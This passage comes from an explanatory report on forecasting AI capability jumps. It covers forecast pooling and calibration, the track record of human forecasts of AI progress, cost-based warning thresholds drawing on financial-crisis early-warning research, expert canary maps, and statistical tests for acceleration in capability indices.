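
The gap is 2D. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that this relation also holds for a wider family of scores. Gneiting and Ranjan reach the same conclusion through the probability integral transform (PIT). The PIT of a weighted average of forecasts is the weighted average of their PITs, so if one forecast has a PIT of 0.9 and another has 0.3, equal weights give 0.6. Averaging pulls the values towards the middle, which produces a hump in the PIT histogram.

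The extra width that comes from averaging often helps, because real forecasts tend to be too narrow. An important exception, cited in *Forecast combinations*, is that the average can stay overconfident if the individual forecasts are overconfident but agree with one another. This is the more likely problem for AI capability, because most candidate models extend the same few years of data and use predictors that have risen together.

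### Correcting the combined forecast

Statisticians have several ways to make a weighted average narrower. The table applies them to models A, B and C with their posterior weights. The settings in the last two rows are invented.

| Method | Chance of a score above 175 | What it needs besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of probabilities | 9.2% | nothing |
| Weighted average of quantiles | 1.5% | nothing |
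| Logarithmic pool | 0.3% | nothing |
| Spread-adjusted average, c = 0.7 | 6.6% | past forecasts and outcomes, to estimate c |
| Beta-transformed average, α = β = 2 | 2.4% | past forecasts and outcomes, to estimate α and β |

Averaging quantiles means averaging the models' medians, their 95th percentiles, and so on. For normal distributions, this averages the means and the standard deviations, so disagreement between the models doesn't widen the combined forecast. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* shows that the combined forecast is still underconfident when the separate forecasts are calibrated, but no more so than the ordinary average.

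The logarithmic pool multiplies the models' densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the product so that it sums to one. A value keeps much probability only if every model gives it some. A and C give almost no chance to a score above 175, so the pooled probability is close to zero despite B's 27%. *Forecast combinations* describes a different logarithmic pool, which takes a weighted geometric mean of cumulative probabilities. That version gives 10% in this example, so a forecaster who reports using a logarithmic pool should state which one.

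The spread-adjusted average multiplies the width of each model's distribution by a factor c before averaging. A suitable c is below 1 when the models are calibrated or too wide, and above 1 when they are too narrow. In the example with three independent amounts, c would need to be about 0.71 to reduce the stated variance to 1.5.

The beta-transformed average first forms the ordinary weighted average and then bends its cumulative distribution:

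F_new(y) = B(Σⱼ wⱼFⱼ(y))

B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. It leaves the forecast unchanged when both parameters equal 1, and narrows it when they are equal and larger than 1, because it pushes cumulative probabilities away from one half. With α = β = 2, for instance, 0.83 becomes about 0.92. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that the forecaster has to estimate these parameters from training data.

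Yes-or-no forecasts allow a simpler correction. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that language models asked for the probabilities of world events give answers too close to 50%. For example, a model might give only 60% to an event that deserves 85%. The paper corrected this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past probabilities and outcomes. The simplest form multiplies the log odds by a constant. Doubling the log odds turns 60% into 69% and 9.2% into 1.0%.

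Alur and colleagues had plenty of outcomes, including a benchmark of 1,610 prediction-market questions. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) likewise relies on an archive of forecasts and outcomes large enough for a histogram of PIT values. Forecasters of AI capability have nothing comparable. A correction learned from a few ordinary years could also do serious harm, because narrow forecasts would score well in those years and the correction would then remove most of the probability of a jump. For a warning system, the uncorrected weighted average seems the safer default until a long record shows that it is too wide. Using it would probably reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly. One comparison cited in *Forecast combinations* found that the plain average and the more elaborate pools did not differ substantially in performance.

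A newer approach builds an interval directly from past errors. Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, start with a trial value for the next outcome and add it to the data as if it had happened. They refit every candidate model and recalculate the weights, then compare the trial value's error with the errors on the real data:

π = (1 + number of real errors at least as large) ÷ (n + 1)

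They repeat this for many trial values. A 90% interval contains every value for which π is above 0.10. None of the candidate models has to be true, and the method works with many weighting rules.

The formula requires at least nine AI systems for a 90% interval and 19 for a 95% interval. With only eight, π can't fall below 1/9, or 0.11, so the 90% interval is infinitely wide. With 25, the 90% interval keeps a trial value if at least two real errors are as large as the error that value would imply, so its width depends heavily on the largest real errors.

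Qu and colleagues had more data than that. Their simulated time series gave coverage close to the target with 100 observations and closer with 200, and their test on house prices used 414 sales. They also have to assume either that the order of the data doesn't matter or that the process is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. A forecast of next year's best AI system breaks the first assumption because that system always comes last in the order, and a capability jump breaks the second.

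### What eight forecasts can prove

Suppose a forecaster has published eight independent 90% intervals. Even if their true coverage is 90%, the chance of six or fewer hits is

1 − 0.9⁸ − 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ = 0.19

About one in five forecasters whose 90% intervals are well calibrated would get six or fewer hits out of eight. A forecaster whose intervals cover only 70% of outcomes has a 26% chance of getting seven or eight hits, and would then look well calibrated. Exactly six hits is only twice as likely with 70% coverage as with 90%, so that record should barely change anyone's opinion of the forecaster.

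Distinguishing 90% coverage from 80% takes about 70 to 80 independent forecasts, if the forecaster accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At eight forecasts a year, collecting that many would take roughly nine years. A PIT histogram of one year's forecasts is also hard to read, because eight values in ten bins leave at least two empty regardless of the forecaster's skill. *Forecasting* (2020) advises choosing the number of bins carefully when the test set is small.

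These calculations assume independence, which forecasts of AI progress rarely have. If the hits and misses on n forecasts all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information about coverage as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Eight forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. In an extreme case, one surprise that happens in a tenth of all years makes all eight intervals miss together. Each interval then has exactly 90% coverage, but the record is eight out of eight in most years and zero out of eight in the others.

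### How well people have forecast AI progress

No averaged statistical model of AI capability has a long public record, so the best evidence comes from combined human forecasts. AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast what would happen in 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI analysed the results. The last column shows how often individual respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome.

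| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
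| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

About 81% of the intervals for the five benchmarks contained the outcome, almost exactly the target, but only about 65% did for the other two questions. The OSWorld share may still reflect the old outcome of 66.3%, which Epoch AI raised after publishing its analysis.

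The table covers 906 intervals but only seven outcomes. A single result, 82% on Cybench, determined whether each of 130 intervals was correct. The 81% therefore shows that respondents' intervals were about the right width for five results in one year, which is much weaker evidence than 684 separate tests would be.

The revenue forecast was the largest miss. Many respondents who explained their reasoning assumed revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year. The starting figure was also out of date, since it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

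The SWE-bench forecast was too high. One possible explanation is that faulty questions kept scores near 80%. Epoch AI doubted this because earlier analyses put the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10%, but OpenAI's later audit found faulty tests in about 16% of the benchmark, which makes the explanation more plausible.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for systems acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% every time. The average would have been 0.12 if the last rating hadn't risen, so a single outcome determines whether these forecasts look good or useless.

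The Forecasting Research Institute has found larger underestimates. Its 2022 tournament brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
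| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture by 2024 than the world achieved. So a general reluctance to forecast technological progress doesn't explain their misses on AI.

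Across all 38 resolved questions in the tournament, the group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. The median still didn't beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Anyone who proposes an averaged forecast of AI capability should therefore compare it with a plain trend line.

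A later panel made a similar error. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the best score AI systems would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

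The size of that miss is uncertain. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. Solving five of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. The four leading systems at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, so the jump from one system's score to the next overstates how much AI systems as a group had improved. We also can't tell from a median whether the experts were overconfident, because that depends on how much probability they gave to scores of 33% or more.

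The forecasts tended to underestimate AI capability, though not always. The tournament's forecasts were too low on all four results, and so was the panel's forecast on its coding benchmark. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, four of the five benchmark medians were too low, but two of those were nearly exact, and the fifth was too high. The survey's results probably differ partly because its respondents expected unusually fast progress. But respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored no better than the rest, so this record gives forecasters little reason to give either group more weight.

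Several low forecasts from the same survey are weaker evidence of bias than the same number of independent errors. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability. A single release can also change several answers. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 raised the best known FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 and about 10% above it afterwards, so the final median was nearly perfect partly because these errors cancelled out.

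The tournament shows how much this dependence matters. If its four AI results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of all four happening, which would be overwhelming evidence against their judgement. But better language models helped to produce all four. If the results were so closely linked that the Olympiad gold medal would almost guarantee the other three, the chance of all four would be close to 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The forecast would still be poor, but it would amount to one serious misjudgement about the pace of AI progress rather than four separate ones.

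## Turning a probability into a warning

In the invented example, models A, B and C together give a 9.2% chance that the best capability score will exceed 175 next year. Whether that justifies a warning depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed jump, and p the probability of a jump. Then

expected cost of raising the alarm = (1 − p)F

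expected cost of staying silent = pM

Raising the alarm costs less on average when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The right-hand side is the warning threshold. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and the combined forecast is just below it, so there is no warning. If a miss is nineteen times as bad, the threshold drops to 5% and the forecast triggers a warning. A forecaster who had kept only A, the best-fitting model, would not issue a warning in either case, because the jump has a 0.04% chance under A.

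M should include only losses that a warning could prevent. Suppose a precaution costs c whether or not the jump happens, and prevents a loss of L if it does. Then F is c, M is L − c, and the threshold is c/L. A 10% threshold suits a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. Cheaper precautions should have lower thresholds, so a regulator might order extra tests when the probability of a jump reaches 5%, but delay a release only when it reaches 30%.

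The forecaster's technical choices can determine whether a warning is issued. Every forecast in this table uses the same 25 invented AI systems. The last column shows how many times worse than a false alarm a miss must be for a warning to make sense, which is (1 − p)/p.

| Forecast | Chance of a score above 175 | Cost ratio needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.04% | 2,500 |
| Average of the three models' quantiles | 1.5% | 66 |
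| Average of probabilities, with a duplicate of A | 5.7% | 17 |
| Average of probabilities, BIC weights | 9.2% | 9.9 |
| Average of probabilities, AIC weights | 13.2% | 6.6 |
| B alone | 27% | 2.7 |

A forecaster should publish the probability along with any alarm, so that readers who weigh false alarms against missed jumps differently can apply their own thresholds. The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If events given a 9% chance happen 15% of the time, a forecaster with a 10% threshold will not warn of them, even though 15% is above the threshold.

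### Missed jumps, false alarms and lead time

A lower threshold catches more jumps but raises more false alarms. Suppose a forecaster has made 100 forecasts and jumps followed 12 of them.

| Threshold | Jumps caught, of 12 | False alarms, of 88 | Total cost if M = 9F | Total cost if M = 19F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 5 | 68F | 138F |
| 10% | 9 | 21 | 48F | 78F |
| 5% | 11 | 47 | 56F | 66F |

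The 10% threshold gives the lowest loss when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the 5% threshold gives the lowest loss when a miss is nineteen times as bad, as the formula predicts.

The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve shows the same trade-off for every possible threshold by plotting the share of jumps caught against the share of quiet periods that set off an alarm. In the example, it passes through 42% of jumps caught and 6% of quiet periods with an alarm, then 75% and 24%, then 92% and 53%. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast made before a jump gave a higher probability than a randomly chosen forecast made before a quiet period. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Joining the example's points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.81.

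The ROC curve depends only on the order of the forecasts, from most to least probable. Halving every probability would leave the curve unchanged but would eliminate many alarms at a fixed threshold. The curve also doesn't reflect how rare jumps are. In the example, 9 of the 30 alarms at the 10% threshold are correct. If jumps were ten times rarer and the true and false positive rates stayed the same, only about 4% of alarms would be correct.

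Many forecasters choose a threshold by trying several on past data and keeping the one with the lowest loss. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, argue against this because the chosen threshold partly fits noise and moves whenever new data arrive. In the invented example, a change to a single event out of 100 would have halved the chosen threshold. If one of the 26 false alarms between the 5% and 10% thresholds had been a real jump, the loss would have been 55F at the 5% threshold and 57F at the 10% threshold, even with M at nine times F.

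Sarlin and von Schweinitz recommend setting the threshold solely by how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and show that this is the best choice in the long run. For example, a 20% threshold suits someone for whom a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. They also propose building this ratio into the model, by giving the periods before a crisis more weight in the fit, and then using a fixed threshold of 50%. In their tests on simulated data and two published models of financial crises, both approaches predicted new data better on average than fitted thresholds did. In the journal version, Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021) claim only similar or better performance. The case for setting the threshold by relative harm is even stronger for AI, because there are hardly any past jumps to fit a threshold to.

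An alarm's *lead time*, the interval between the alarm and the event, also has to be longer than the precautions take. Averaging METR's three rising growth curves gives a 36% chance of a one-month time horizon by the end of 2027 and 94% by the end of 2028, so a probability threshold means little unless the forecaster states the period it covers. A long period makes an alarm easier to justify but leaves it vague about when the event will happen. Wang and Zong (2020), in *Are Crises Predictable?*, make this criticism of financial warning systems that predict only whether a crisis will happen within some period, which leaves their lead time unmeasured.

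### Early warning of financial crises

Economists have tested warning systems on financial crises for decades. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) uses the *signals approach*, which monitors several economic indicators that tend to behave unusually before a currency crisis. An indicator passing its threshold counts as a warning of a crisis within 24 months. The thresholds balance the risks of many false signals and many missed crises. Exports and departures of the real exchange rate from its trend were among the best indicators.

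The signals approach had limited success on later crises. Edison extended it in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* lists the shortcomings Edison found, including many false alarms and an inability to predict exactly when crises would occur. It also cites a comparison in which a regression model that combined several indicators did only slightly better than the signals approach, though both beat random guessing.

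Holopainen and Sarlin (2015), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, provide the closest test of averaging for this purpose. Their quarterly data cover 15 European Union countries from 1976 to 2014 and include 15 banking crises and 14 indicators, such as house prices, credit growth and government debt. They compared twelve methods, from a threshold on a single indicator to neural networks, and four ways of combining them. An alarm counted as correct if a crisis began 5 to 12 quarters later. They left out the four quarters before each crisis, the crisis itself and the two years after it, because these are not normal times.

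They assumed that a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm and scored each method by its *relative usefulness*:

relative usefulness = 1 − (cost of the method's errors ÷ cost of the better of two simple policies)

The two simple policies are always raising the alarm and never raising it. A perfect method scores 100%, and a method scores below zero if it does worse than the better simple policy. In one test, the weighted average missed 10 of the 91 quarters that preceded a crisis and raised false alarms in 44 of 251 quiet quarters. If each miss counts as 4 and each false alarm as 1, its errors total 10 × 4 + 44 = 84. Always raising the alarm would have given a total of 251, so the score is 1 − 84/251, or 67%.

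The table gives the relative usefulness of the four combinations and four of the single methods. For the first column, Holopainen and Sarlin split the data at random into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine, repeating this 500 times. For the second, they predicted each quarter from 2005 onwards, fitting each method only to earlier data. For the third, they repeated the second procedure with 500 random resamples of the countries and periods used for fitting.

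| Method | Random splits | In time order | In time order, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by past performance | 88% | 77% | 67% |
| Plain average | 83% | 79% | 64% |
| Best method on past data | 84% | 81% | 56% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 74% | 29% |
| Neural network | 90% | 76% | 39% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92% | 78% | 37% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 48% | 20% |
| Best single indicator | 4% | −39% | −30% |

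The nearest-neighbours method, which looks up the most similar past cases, ranks first when the data are split at random, but this probably overstates how well it predicts. A random split can test the method on a country's data from one quarter after fitting it to the same country's data from the next quarter, so the method can find a near-copy of the case it has to predict. Holopainen and Sarlin acknowledge that random splits favour flexible methods for this kind of reason.

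Averaging helped most in the third column, where the data used for fitting varied. The best single method fell to 39%, but the two averages stayed above 60%. Here too, weighting by past performance added little to the plain average, a gain of three percentage points with standard errors of 5 and 6 points.

The majority vote did much worse than the averages because it ignores how strongly each method favours an alarm. It would also be a poor choice for A, B and C. At a 5% threshold, only B would vote for an alarm, so the majority vote would not raise one, even though the averaged probability is above the threshold.

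The time-order tests are less convincing than they look. They start in 2005, so their 91 pre-crisis quarters come largely from the run-up to the global crisis of 2007–08, which hit many countries at once. The methods also had some help from hindsight, because the data used to fit them already labelled 2005 as preceding a crisis, which a forecaster in 2006 couldn't have known. When Holopainen and Sarlin left out the quarters whose status was still unknown, the average score of the single methods fell from 46% to 32%, and that of the combinations from 77% to 67%. Part of the fall may be because they also had to drop one indicator for lack of data.

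Other researchers disagree about which single method works better. Wang and Zong cite a 2019 study by Beutel and colleagues, which found that logistic regression predicts banking crises fairly well and that machine-learning methods need improvement before anyone relies on them. Wang and Zong prefer machine learning, based on tests on Chinese currency and stock markets. This dispute strengthens the case for averaging, because a forecaster can't be sure in advance which kind of method will do better.

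Holopainen and Sarlin also checked whether each probability was clearly above or below its threshold. They refitted the methods on resampled data and set aside the cases where the difference could be due to chance. Nearly every method did better on the remaining cases, though some had few left. One type of neural network made no errors, but only 287 of the original 1,152 quarters remained for it.

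The forecast from A, B and C would probably be one of the unclear cases. If resampling moved B's weight between 0.05 and 0.9, the chance of a score above 175 would range from about 1% to 25%, which includes both thresholds. Someone who has to act today should still use the same decision rule, because the expected losses depend only on the average probability. But the range suggests that testing another AI system before deciding could be worth the delay.

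### What Bayesian model averaging found about the 2008 crisis

Several economists have applied BMA to the 2008 crisis, which the established warning signs had not clearly predicted. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* reviews these studies. Christofides and colleagues examined four dimensions of the crisis: banking, the balance of payments, exchange rate pressure, and recession. No single indicator predicted all four, and each indicator's importance varied by dimension. They argue that earlier researchers agreed on indicators such as foreign currency reserves largely because many had considered only models that fitted one theory.

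The other studies in the review also found that different indicators mattered for different outcomes. Feldkircher and colleagues found that inflation worsened pressure on exchange rates and that international reserves eased it. In a separate study of the damage to the wider economy, Feldkircher found that countries with rapid growth in credit or economic activity before the crisis tended to be less resilient. Chen and colleagues grouped the indicators by theory and averaged over both the groups and the indicators within them. They found that financial policies and trade links were the groups most relevant to how countries fared.

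These studies mostly explain which countries suffered most in a crisis that had already happened, so they are weak evidence that BMA would have predicted it. A forecasting comparison by Ouysse, described in the same review, is more relevant to warnings. Ouysse forecast monthly inflation and output growth in the United States using 24 versions of BMA and two versions of a method that first condenses the predictors into a few components. The condensing method was better at predicting ordinary departures from the expected path, while BMA was better at predicting extreme events. According to the review, BMA would therefore suit a cautious forecaster, while the other method might suit someone who weighs all errors equally.

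### What carries over to AI

The cost-based threshold applies to any calibrated probability, so AI forecasters can use it unchanged. They can also test their models in time order. Studies of the 2008 crisis suggest that rises in coding ability and in general capability may need different predictors, as banking crises and recessions did.

The main difference from AI is that finance has many past crises to learn from. Kaminsky (2000) examined 102 financial crises in 20 countries. Holopainen and Sarlin had only 15 crises, but they could pool data from 15 countries with separate governments, banks and housing markets. AI has only one short record of progress, with very few jumps. Treating each AI company as a separate country would help only a little, because companies adopt one another's methods and often buy the same chips.

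There have been too few jumps to measure what share of them a warning system would catch. If a system had caught three out of four, the 95% interval for its true rate would run from about 19% to 99%. A forecaster can estimate the false alarm rate by simulating years of steady progress, but simulated jumps don't show whether real ones have any warning signs.

Economists can also consult published lists of crises, which Holopainen and Sarlin used to decide which alarms were correct. AI forecasters have no agreed list of jumps, so they need to write down what will count as a jump before they issue an alarm. Scoring is harder still if a company responds to an alarm by slowing down, because that may prevent the jump and make a correct alarm look false.

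### Warning signs chosen by experts

When no AI system has yet shown any sign of a capability, there is no data to fit a model to. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose asking experts which earlier advances would show that such a capability is getting closer. They call these advances "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. *Canaries in Technology Mines* presents an early version of the same method.

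Organisers first choose an event to watch for, such as AI that makes election manipulation much cheaper. They then ask experts about obstacles in their own fields. A machine-learning researcher might describe the limits of current methods, and a psychologist might describe human abilities that machines lack. Overcoming each obstacle becomes a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest starting with interviews and then surveying a larger group to see which milestones most experts accept.

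The experts next draw a map of how the milestones depend on one another. An arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second possible. They can draw the map together or merge individual maps, and vote on disagreements. A milestone becomes a canary if many arrows lead out of it, or if it lies on the only route to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate this with AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful tasks. The milestones came from interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science and neuroscience. The two authors drew the map on their own, however, so the example lacks the group discussion that is supposed to make the method reliable. It has three candidate canaries:

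- Representing a situation as separate, reusable parts, which they expect to support grammar, mathematical reasoning and the forming of concepts.
- Flexible memory, which they expect to help a system keep learning and revise old interpretations.
- Reasoning about things that can't be seen directly, such as another person's intentions.

These canaries are hard to check because their definitions don't include a test score that counts as success. The map shows mathematical reasoning as dependent on the first canary, and AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Without an agreed test, we can't tell whether they had already acquired the underlying ability or the map was wrong about the dependency. Cremer and Whittlestone describe the method as an untested prototype and say that only trials can show how accurate it is.

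The financial results are another reason not to rely on a single canary. The best single indicator did worse than no indicator in both of Holopainen and Sarlin's time-order tests, although they note that single indicators did much better when misses carried more weight. Cremer and Whittlestone also prefer some wasted monitoring to a missed advance, and suggest a low bar for what counts as a canary. The cost-based threshold follows the same logic, but experts can't calculate how low to set the bar if their map has no probabilities.

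A forecaster can combine a canary with the statistical forecast if experts estimate how informative the canary is. Suppose they expect it to appear this year in 60% of cases where a jump follows and in 20% of cases where none does. Seeing it then triples the odds of a jump, which raises the 9.2% forecast to about 23%, well above the 10% threshold. These numbers are invented, and real estimates would be rough. The calculation also assumes that the canary adds information that isn't already in the forecast. If it appears as a higher benchmark score that the forecast already includes, the forecaster would count the same evidence twice.

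Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that drawing the map could speed up AI progress by showing researchers which problems to work on. They also assume that some time will pass between a canary and the advances that depend on it, but accept that those advances could sometimes follow very quickly. They suggest adding estimates of timing to the maps. A canary that appears too late for anyone to act has no value as a warning, even if it reliably precedes the jump.

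## Detecting a change of pace in capability measures

A lasting rise in the pace of AI progress is harder to spot than a single surprising score, because it takes several releases to show and noise can look like one. Researchers usually look for such a rise by fitting a line with one bend to the scores of the leading AI systems and comparing the slopes before and after the bend.

### Fitting a line with one bend

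The bent line has the equation

C(t) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the date and τ is the date of the bend. Capability rises by b per year before the bend and by b + c per year after it, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b.

The ratio depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles every seven months curves upward when plotted in minutes, but forms a straight line when plotted as a logarithm. Forecasters use the logarithm because otherwise any steady exponential growth would look like an acceleration.

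A change of pace is hard to judge soon after it happens. In an invented example, capability rises by a steady 10 points a year throughout, a new leading system comes out every month, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A forecaster checks whether the pace has changed since a fixed date. Two months after that date, there is an 18% chance that the estimated pace since then is more than twice the earlier pace by luck alone. The chance falls to 6% after three months and is negligible after six. If the random errors are twice as large, the three-month chance is 22%.

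Forecasters rarely know when the pace changed, so they try many dates and keep the one that fits best. This search raises the chance of a false alarm, because noise will make some date look like a turning point. If each of ten dates had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would give a false alarm about 40% of the time. Real tests at nearby dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. Forecasters can correct for this by running the same search on simulated records of steady progress and counting how often the best turning point looks as strong as the one found in the real data.

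### How often the test is wrong

Ho and colleagues tried the method on simulated data, where they knew whether the pace had changed. They generated AI systems whose capability rose steadily and then sped up, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout. In their example settings, 600 systems were released over ten years, and each was tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers discarded scores near 0% or 100%, estimated capability from the rest, and fitted a line that bends at an unknown date, focusing on the leading systems. They counted an acceleration as detected when the slope ratio passed a threshold.

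The test detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and all systems sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every system sped up than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

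On data with no acceleration, the test still reported one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The quick detections and the false alarms probably have the same cause. Two or three months after a bend, the later slope is estimated from very few systems, so the estimated ratio varies widely and can pass the threshold whether or not the pace has changed. That would also explain why a fourfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a twofold one.

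The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how common real accelerations are. Suppose that 10% of periods contain a real acceleration and that the test detects 90% of those. Out of 1,000 periods, the test would detect 90 of the 100 real accelerations and raise 342 false alarms in the other 900, so 90 of its 432 alarms, or 21%, would be correct.

| False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are correct | Chance of an acceleration if there is no alarm |
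|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 16% | 2.4% |

An alarm therefore only doubles the probability of an acceleration, from 10% to 21%, while the absence of an alarm cuts it to about 2%. A 21% probability can still justify a low-cost precaution under the cost-based threshold. But if a forecaster repeats the test every quarter, a 38% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm in 85% of years without an acceleration, assuming the four tests are independent. Real quarterly tests overlap, so the actual figure is somewhat lower.

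Ho and colleagues recommend using the test alongside other evidence to flag periods for further investigation. They call their method fairly ad hoc and suggest that techniques designed for repeated testing might reduce its false alarms.

### The acceleration of 2024

On the real record, the same procedure puts the bend in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rose by 0.352 a year before the bend and 0.689 a year after it, a ratio of 1.95. Their formula linking capability to METR's time horizon implies that the horizon's doubling time fell from 6.4 months to 3.3. METR's analysis had found a possible change from seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75.

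A ratio of 1.95 is just below the researchers' threshold of 2, so the test would not have raised an alarm. This is a weakness of the threshold more than evidence against an acceleration. If the pace doubles and the estimate is unbiased, the estimated ratio will fall below 2 about half the time, however much data the forecaster collects. Detecting doublings reliably requires a threshold well below 2, which produces more false alarms.

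Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in the ECI, but this provides little independent confirmation because the index uses the same method and much of the same data. For METR's time horizon, Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024.

A longer study from April 2026, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, compares eight growth curves on four measures. Epoch AI used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which AI systems write machine-learning code. The eight curves were:

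- a straight line
- two separate lines, for reasoning and non-reasoning systems
- a line with at most one bend, chosen by BIC
- a line with a gradual, logarithmic acceleration
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, predicted everything that came later, then added one observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their root-mean-square error over the six months after each cut-off. It also ran the analysis with the data prepared in different ways. One version filled in a score for every day between releases, because frequent releases can otherwise make progress look faster than it is.

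The pair of separate lines was the best candidate for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning systems started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other systems. Epoch AI calls this strong evidence of acceleration, but could not settle on a precise growth rate because several other curves that bend upwards also predicted well. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 had no reasoning systems to fit the second line to and little reason to include it.

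Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a straight line predicted them best. The benchmark allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before the first reasoning systems, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

Epoch AI selects among the curves rather than averaging them. To check how robust each ranking is, it removes one observation or a short block of days at a time and lists as "best-performing" every curve that beats the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. A natural way to average them would be to give the listed curves equal weights and report the spread of their forecasts, instead of giving readers several growth rates without probabilities.

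### Claude Mythos Preview

A bend near the end of the record is much harder to measure than the one in 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describing the system's tests and risks. The company tracks its systems on its own version of the capability index, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Mythos Preview was clearly above the previous trend, but the size of the apparent acceleration depended on the date chosen for the bend.

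| System at which the bend occurs | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | about 4.3 |

Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so one extra point in Mythos Preview's score adds about 6 points a year to the slope of the line between them and 0.4 to the ratio. A ratio of 4.3 therefore depends mostly on one system's score.

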